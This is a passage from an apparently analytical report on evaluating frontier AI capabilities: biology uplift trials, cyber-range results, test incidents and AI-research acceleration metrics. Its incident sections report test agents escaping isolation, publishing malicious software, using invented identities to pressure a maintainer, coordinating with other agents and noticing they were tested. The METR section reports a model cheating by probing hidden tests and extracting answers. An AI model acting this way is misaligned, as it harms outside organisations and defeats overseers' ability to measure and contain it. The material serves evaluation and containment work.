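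The small groups are another reason for that caution. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points for both the control score and the Opus 4 score. If that margin is the standard deviation among nine people, the 95% range for the ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the uncertainty of the average, the range is wider. Under the first interpretation, the model clearly helped people write better plans, but the trial cannot show that the ratio is below 2.8 under either interpretation.

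The upper threshold may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg noticed that, with a control score of 25%, a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a gain of 80 percentage points, would require 105%. If the scale ends at 100%, no model could have reached either level, and the trial could never have ruled the capability in. Anthropic didn't specify in its card whether the scale ends there.

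Anthropic had other tests to consider as well:

| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% on one and 72% on the other, with five attempts |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on at least 27 | Better on 17 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
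| Three days of questioning by Deloitte's biosecurity experts | None; the experts gave a judgement | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but critical errors in others |

The 33 questions alone would have suggested that Opus 4 was no more dangerous than its predecessor, which had done better than experts on 18 of them, while the first virology task alone would have suggested that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave the 33 questions less weight because it considered the human graders' scores unreliable.

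Few other developers had anything similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial involving people.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM help for novices carries over into a real laboratory. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Earlier published studies of hands-on work had at most ten participants or were short.

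The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they may have known some biology despite their limited laboratory experience. All received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off.

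Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that doesn't cause disease, and measuring RNA. The researchers chose tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence but don't combine into anything dangerous. Participants were given a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

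The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models making no difference, cutting the success rate by three quarters, or more than doubling it.

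The results showed some signs that the models helped. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers recorded. These leads aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late stage has also passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be.

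Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They conclude that the average benefit per task was probably modest and that an effect above 2.6 is unlikely. The benefit could still be large on one task, and if that task is the bottleneck, the scenario depends mostly on it.

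### How many people such a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that a study with about 75 people per group would have a 90% chance of detecting. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were also too high.

The group-size formula in the hospital example used a factor of 13, which gives a 95% chance of detecting a real difference. The more common standard is an 80% chance (80% power), for which the factor is about 7.84.

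Suppose a model doubles the success rate from the 6.6% that Hong and colleagues observed to 13.2%. Then

n = 7.84 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 320

The trial would need about 640 people in total, more than four times as many as it had. At 156 hours each, they would spend about 100,000 hours in the laboratory. Testing only for an improvement, as this trial did, would require about 250 people per group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a 95% chance of detection, which would require about 525 people per group.

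The difference between the two rates matters most because the formula squares it. Hong and colleagues planned for a gap of 21.6 percentage points, but doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. They calculated afterwards that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

An evaluator can use fewer participants by choosing an outcome that more people reach. Detecting the observed increase in success at growing cells, from 55.3% to 68.8%, would take about 200 people per group. But many people managed that task without a model, so it probably wasn't the main obstacle, and help with it would change the risk less. A longer trial might be better because more people would have time to finish. Hong and colleagues suggest either this or a larger pilot study to estimate the success rate before the main trial.

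### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagree

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model answers questions that experts have written in technical language. But a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that people without a background in the field may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

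In the trial, models also often suggested the wrong fragments and materials for assembling DNA. People with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that models often quickly gave answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined participants' conversations from the trial. It found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. A high score on troubleshooting questions did little to predict whether the models could choose DNA fragments.

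The trial also casts doubt on the usual ranking of the obstacles. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, which people normally learn from someone experienced. The researchers expected it to be difficult, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA or producing the virus. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so video may teach some of the manual skill of growing cells without a model's help.

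Participants may not have got the most out of the models. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although models can interpret images of experiments. Better training might have increased the benefit, but people who used the models more weren't clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The AI Security Institute, however, reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model succeeded more often. Keen participants might both use a model more and work harder, so neither result shows that heavier use causes success.

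The trial was easier than the scenario in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and they could attempt to produce the virus without having assembled the DNA themselves, because the researchers supplied it. A real attacker would have neither advantage, but could work for longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings, which the trial prohibited, and ask other people for help.

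The disagreement looks larger than it is because there were so few completions. The trial would probably have missed a 50% increase in the completion rate, for example. The evidence is consistent with models helping novices a lot with written plans and a little with laboratory work, but it can't establish how much they help in the laboratory.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking how well success at a safe proxy predicts success at similar tasks before relying on the proxy for the dangerous task. It suggests that, at a minimum, the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on tasks it wasn't fitted to. Here, each novice could write a protocol and then attempt the work in the lab. If those who wrote the best protocols did no better in the lab than the others, evaluators would have to stop treating protocol writing as a warning sign for novices.

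The models in the trial are also out of date. Participants mostly used models available at the end of June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the problems from the trial, including which DNA fragments to use. Better advice removes one reason for the participants' failures, but the reanalysis covered only the advice, so it can't show whether novices would now finish the work. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

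### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These included measures to stop the model helping with certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger security against theft of the weights. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model required them. It released the weaker Sonnet 4 under the previous level, ASL-2.

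Anthropic's policy at the time required the higher level unless the company had established that a model was far enough below the threshold. The planning trial's ratio of 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to establish that. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had also prepared the protections in advance, so it could adopt them as a precaution without starting from nothing.

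Ho and Berg argue that the published tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still consider the decision largely justified, because the tests couldn't rule out that possibility. The two judgements are consistent if the developer carries the burden of proof, as it did under Anthropic's policy. A sceptic could object that, under this rule, poor tests lead to stronger safeguards whatever the true risk. That is a reason to fund better tests, but it doesn't show that the company should have released the model without protections.

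OpenAI took a similar precaution later in 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safety measures that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

All of these companies acted before Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. If the trial had come first, it would have been a weak argument for removing the safeguards, because it couldn't rule out a doubling of novices' success. It would, however, have been a good reason not to claim that anyone had demonstrated the danger.

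### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 assessments distinguished two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is close to the biological part of the old ASL-3 threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons and much more capable attackers.

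The June 2026 system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers the related Mythos 5, treats both models as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that they don't cross the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic also treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

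Anthropic can treat a model as having reached CB-1 without proof that a novice can make a pathogen with it, and no laboratory trial has shown this. Because the company applies the safeguards anyway, it no longer has to settle the question before each release. Weaker models can still get a different assessment. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain.

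The harder decision is therefore now about the well-resourced team, not the novice, and the wording of the threshold matters a great deal. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a third-party record of company policies, CB-2 used to refer to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revised version requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model can help a team substantially without replacing its best specialist, so Mythos 5 might have come closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

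Anthropic also concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that this finding depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of had appeared in May, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, so automated tests for this threshold had also fallen behind the decision they were meant to inform.

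## Worked example: an attack on a company network, and tests that cause harm themselves

Biology evaluators use harmless stand-ins because they can't let a novice make a dangerous virus as a test. Cyber evaluators can run tests that are much closer to the event they fear. In this scenario, someone gives an AI agent access to a company's network, and the agent takes over the network without further human help. An evaluator can build a test network from the software that real companies use, fill it with invented data, and let the agent attack it. But an agent that can break into the test network can also break into other people's computers if it can reach them.

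### Why isolated puzzles stopped being enough

Evaluators long measured hacking skill mainly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

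That score doesn't show whether the model can carry out an attack. A real intrusion links dozens of steps across several machines and can take human experts days or weeks. Multiplying the puzzle scores gives far too low an estimate. If each step of a 32-step attack were as hard as an expert challenge, and the model had one try at each, it would complete the attack with probability 0.73³², or about once in 24,000 attempts. But in AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack, Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten. Many steps of an attack are probably easier than an expert puzzle, and an agent can often retry a step that fails.

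Separate puzzles can also overestimate an agent's ability to attack a network, because an agent that starts each puzzle afresh never has to remember a password it found hours earlier.

### The Last Ones

AISI calls the simulation "The Last Ones". It is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software functions. The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, so an evaluator can see how far each run got.

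Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a later version that AISI tested in May finished in six of ten attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

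The intervals below contain the true success rates with which each result is reasonably compatible.

| Model on The Last Ones | Complete runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for the two Mythos versions overlap widely. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes in total, their counts would differ by three or more 37% of the time. So the table alone is weak evidence that the later version was better.

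Ten runs can be enough to show that a model's success rate is above a threshold such as the hospital committee's 10%. Three successes fall just short of showing this, since a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would get at least three 7% of the time. Six successes are enough, because such a model would get at least six only about once in 7,000 series of ten runs. But all ten runs used the same network, so the intervals don't show how the model would do against a different one.

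The record of steps shows where an agent got stuck, which the number of complete runs doesn't. When the April version failed to solve Cooling Tower, AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial equipment. The failure was therefore hardly any evidence about its ability to attack that equipment. To test that ability, an evaluator can start some runs with the office systems already under the agent's control.

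As with the hospital checkpoints, completing an average of 16 of the 32 steps doesn't amount to half an attack, because the remaining steps may be much harder. AISI also capped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached the cap.

### What the simulation leaves out

The Last Ones has planted weaknesses, no active defenders, and few of the security tools that companies often use. An agent also faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. If alerts could end the attack, a small risk at each step would add up over a long attack. For example, assume an invented 2% chance of such an alert at each of the 32 steps. The agent would go undetected 52% of the time, which would reduce a 30% success rate to 16%. With an invented 5% chance per step, the success rate would drop to 6%.

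AISI drew a suitably narrow conclusion. It said Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they couldn't distinguish between the strongest models.

### A harder network, solved at first use

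AISI has since built a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without hints from AISI.

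GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (95% interval 74% to 100%), and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion (72% to 100%). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, a split this complete between it and an equally capable GPT-6 Astra would occur by chance in only 1 of 364 comparisons. This difference is clear despite the small number of runs, unlike the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

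Only time and cost now distinguish the two Astra models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. An evaluator who waits for one range to saturate before starting the next will therefore have no useful test for months.

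Several features made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company network. It had automated protection on individual machines but no security team. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well with the simulation. The network was small and had no real users. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. As Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the models in effect started inside the network, though without login details. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from inside and outside the network separately.

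AISI nevertheless calls the result a floor, because better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve it. That is reasonable for what the models can do from this starting position, but not for how often they would succeed against real companies, which may have alert defenders and no such router mistake. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

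The lack of a planted route makes success in Zero Energy more convincing, because the models had to find weaknesses that the designers hadn't put there. It also makes failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, the network might have been secure, whereas in The Last Ones the evaluator knows that a solution exists.

### How tests reached real organisations

By the time AISI published the Zero Energy results, several cyber evaluations had already affected people outside them.

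OpenAI's July 2026 test, which ended in the attack on Hugging Face, was supposed to run in isolation. It used versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model without the usual guardrails. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the incidents, says the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software. Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents, whose activity also involved four accounts on other companies' services. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to an aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight.

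Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which one of its models had reached real organisations' systems. One model had solved its challenge by publishing malicious software in a public registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed anything. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet, so it didn't have to escape the test environment to reach real systems.

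The average rate of three cases in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, is misleading because the risk came from a configuration error. It was concentrated in the affected tests and absent from runs without a connection. In a second scan, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an earlier filter and found no further incidents of similar severity.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a test from Irregular. The test environment should have been isolated but could reach the internet, and the target's invented name happened to match a real website, which the model attacked. Irregular said the incidents its customers had made public came from the same issue in one evaluation scenario. The insider example also came from Irregular, and its actor, capability and threshold were carefully chosen, but that care doesn't protect outsiders if nobody checks the network connection.

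### The AISI case

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet, which let the agents download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

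In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being watchful.

The overall rate of 8% hides large differences between models:

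| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% is an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 leaves its task, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. An ordinary confidence interval would therefore be too narrow. The capability measurement is also less reliable, because a later agent's score may partly reflect an earlier agent's work.

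AISI identified several causes. The agents kept looking for a way to finish a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for tools. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly, so mistakes in the instructions don't fully explain the behavior.

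AISI doesn't know how much the agents treated the outside world as part of a fictional exercise. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's incidents, where the instructions described everything as a simulation. These cases are strong evidence that the models can harm outsiders during a test, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with clear information that the targets were real.

### What AISI changed

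AISI made three changes with support from the NCSC before announcing on 1 October 2026 that it could resume most of its evaluation activity.

AISI tightened its controls on internet access. It had said in its incident report that evaluators would have to justify access for each test instead of granting it by default. Finer controls could, for example, let an agent fetch a tool without letting it create an account or send a message.

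AISI also introduced monitoring meant to flag or block actions outside the task during evaluations. In the July incident, the unsanctioned behaviour began on the 25th, but general security monitoring didn't detect unusual traffic until the 28th. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. In Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026), the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, warns against relying on detection after the fact.

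A quick alert is not enough if nobody acts on it. In September, an OpenAI research model got past a restriction on internet access while trying to answer an ordinary search question. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* (Hebrew for "even the defences were not enough") reports that the alarm went off within about a quarter of an hour, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop didn't work as expected, and staff were unsure whether to end the run. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. The whole delay was more than half of the five hours and 18 minutes that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its fastest solution of Zero Energy.

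The third change was to rethink the design of the tests and their environments. AISI's incident report says evaluators should assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and should limit in advance what it could do if that happens. The institute also planned extra checks that the instructions are correct and the intended route works. These checks improve measurement as well as safety, because a model that fails an impossible task hasn't shown a lack of skill.

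AISI described these changes as one phase of continuing work. The Zero Energy tests ran offline, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, says AISI also monitored the models to keep them within the limits of the test. The router mistake still gave the models more access inside the range than AISI had intended, but its consequences stayed inside the simulation because the tests ran offline.

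### What a test loses without the internet

An agent tested offline can't search for documentation, download tools, open accounts or write to people, as an attacker could, so its score may understate what it could do in the scenario.

This matters much less when the agent succeeds. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy offline, in part by building or repairing their own tools, so a committee can conclude that they have the capability without seeing the test repeated with internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because it may have lacked the skill, or only a tool that any attacker could download in a minute. An evaluator should therefore start offline and consider more access only if the model fails and that failure would support a decision to release it.

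Information is the easiest part of the internet to replace. Evaluators can install common tools beforehand and provide saved copies of web pages. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, OpenAI now trains its models with a large collection of indexed pages that they can search without affecting outside systems. Saved pages go out of date, so an agent can't learn from them about a flaw published last week, although a real attacker could find it online. Evaluators can update the collection before each series of tests and record its date.

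Services that respond to the agent are harder to replace. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a private imitation of the web, with thousands of artificial sites, built to test the browsing agent in Chrome. The agent enters an ordinary web address, and software redirects the request to a local copy. Every run starts from the same clean state, so an agent can't find accounts left by an earlier one, as one did at AISI. The imitation uses real addresses partly because Google found that an obviously artificial address could make the agent suspect a test.

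An imitation built for shopping or downloading a podcast may not suit a hacking test. A simulated code-sharing site may lack the weaknesses of the real one, or have extra weaknesses because its designers wrote it in a hurry. An agent may also try something the designers never considered and get an error that reveals it is in a simulation. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed environments had identified the institute by name, despite efforts to prevent this.

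People are probably the hardest to imitate. A language model playing a software maintainer might accept malicious code that a real maintainer would refuse, which would make the agent look more dangerous than it is. Trained staff who have agreed to take part would be more realistic, but probably more suspicious than people who don't know about the test.

Evaluators can measure how much validity they lose by testing offline if they take models they previously tested online, rerun the same tasks with saved pages and simulated services, and compare the success rates. Detecting a drop from 60% to 40% with 80% power takes about 94 runs in each condition. Ten runs in each would miss such a drop most of the time. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the 188 runs would cost about $32,000. If the earlier online runs still exist, evaluators only need to pay for the offline runs,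 which are half the total.

Some realism cannot be recovered safely. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports a proposal by Ava Callegari to move in stages from simulated networks to monitored environments with authorised targets and decoy data. She would allow evaluators to use outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval. For the hospital scenario, an authorised target could be a real hospital's spare network, used with the hospital's consent and not connected to patient care. Its old machines and odd settings would be more realistic than anything an evaluator is likely to invent.

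Complete physical isolation also has drawbacks. Adler points out that research teams would have to work at the data centres themselves, and OpenAI says that running and supervising its experiments requires some outside connections. An evaluator therefore has to protect the connections that remain, and shouldn't assume that a test labelled "offline" has none.

### Containment before escalation

Under the earlier rules for escalation, the evaluator checks whether a more expensive test could change the decision. For an agent with hacking skills, the evaluator must also consider what harm the test could cause if the model succeeds or strays from its task. A more realistic test usually gives the model better tools, more time and more access, often just after a screening test has shown that the model is unusually capable.

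The hospital committee can write the answers down before it approves a test:

| Question | Rule for the hospital test |
|---|---|
| What does the model gain if it succeeds? | Only invented records, and passwords that work nowhere else |
| What can it reach if it leaves the task? | No outside system; an engineer tries to connect from inside the environment before every series |
| What if one barrier fails? | A separate barrier, with its own settings, must also block the connection |
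| Can the model stop without solving the task? | Yes; the instructions state the limits and accept "no solution found" as an answer |
| Who stops a run? | Software stops it at the first outside connection, and only a named person may restart it |
| What if someone finds a fault later? | The evaluator keeps each run's settings and transcript, so it can identify and warn those affected |

The last rule follows SC Media's suggestion that customers should be able to learn, months later, whether their tests used a faulty configuration. The rule on stopping matters most in a range like Zero Energy, where the evaluator can't promise that a solution exists.

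A rough calculation shows the value of separate barriers. An agent that left its task as often as Mythos 5 did at AISI would do so in about 13 of 60 automated runs. If one barrier stopped 95% of those 13, 0.6 would get through on average. Two independent, equally effective barriers would reduce that to about 0.03. But if both relied on the same faulty network setting, the second would add no protection. After its September incident, OpenAI added two blocking mechanisms and said that either one alone would have prevented the outside access.

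Evaluators can also test for the hazard before they allow access to real systems. In March 2026, AISI introduced tasks that test whether agents can break out of their isolated environments. In September, it reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A model that breaks out or attempts such attacks during testing needs stronger containment, even if its ordinary hacking score is low. The absence of this behavior is weaker evidence, because an agent may behave differently on a harder task or in a longer run.

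Any remaining risk of harm from a test should be subtracted from the test's value. In the earlier example, where unguarded harm counts as a loss of 500 units, the operator test on a flagged model was worth 1.6 units. If the test had a 0.5% chance of causing harm on that scale, its expected damage would be 2.5 units, so the committee should not run it. It could add the safeguards without the test, as it would for any flagged model whose test isn't finished by the deadline. A developer shouldn't be able to claim that a model is too dangerous to test and then release it as though it had passed.

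## Worked example: an AI system that speeds up AI research

In this scenario, an AI company uses its models to write code, run experiments and train their successors, and each generation speeds up work on the next. Nobody intends any harm, but new models may arrive faster than people can find out what they do. Suppose a generation takes six months to develop, and the company's safety team needs three months to test it and build safeguards. If AI triples the speed of development, a new generation arrives every two months, and the team falls further behind each time unless AI also speeds up the safety work.

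The problem can build up before a release because staff use new models first. The company mainly has to decide how closely to guard and supervise its models, and whether to slow down until the checks catch up.

### A target that is a rate

The hospital target was the share of networks in which an operator succeeded. Here the target is how much faster research goes:

S = progress per year with the models ÷ progress per year in the same laboratory without them

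Anthropic has set a threshold of a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, or S = 2. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. In September, it reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the threshold had still not been reached. The speed-up estimate in that card was at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

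Nobody can observe the denominator of the fraction. The biology trial had a group of novices who worked without models, but a company can't run a second copy of itself for a year without AI. It can compare itself with its own past, but its computing power, staff and methods have also changed. Its staff were already using weaker models then, so the comparison misses whatever those models contributed. Other companies are no better as a baseline because they use AI too. Randomly assigning individual tasks to be done with or without AI would give a sound baseline for those tasks, but finishing tasks sooner doesn't necessarily speed up the laboratory's overall progress.

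The top half depends on the scale used to measure progress. If the length of task a model can handle starts at one hour and doubles every six months, it grows by one hour in the first six months and by two in the next. Progress is therefore accelerating in hours but steady in doublings. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It compares how fast the score rises before and after a chosen date, and the result depends heavily on that date. In its estimates from around the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the score had risen 1.86 times as fast since Claude Opus 4.5 as before it, but 4.28 times as fast if the dividing line was the next model, Opus 4.6.

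### Coding tasks and time horizons

The cheapest tests give an agent a research-engineering problem and let a program score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning problems on which evaluators can compare agents with human experts under time limits. PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed time to improve a small language model through further training.

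In all of these tests, someone other than the AI system has chosen the metric to improve. The tests also quickly become too easy. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced about 20% of published results on one benchmark in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. Anthropic acknowledges there that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different lengths on one scale. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks and records how often it finishes each. It then reads a level from a curve, much as in the method described earlier for hacking tasks, with the time a skilled human needs as the measure of difficulty. A common form of the curve is

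P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

where t is the human time for the task, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 11.3 hours doesn't mean that the model works reliably for 11 hours. With an invented steepness of 0.8, it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people two hours or less. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, the horizon also isn't a measure of how long the model can keep running.

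In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to find out what the task's secret tests were. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

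| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for placing a strong model on the curve. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR's earlier estimate for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was precise enough to be useful, with a horizon of 162 minutes and an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

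METR considered none of the Sol figures robust, but still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. This is a fair argument against full automation, but a much weaker argument that Sol would not speed up research, since existing models may already be doing so, in which case a model of similar ability would too.

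The cheating also matters directly to the scenario, because people have to check more of a model's work if it fakes results in real research. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed Sol's misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

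### Giving agents an open research question

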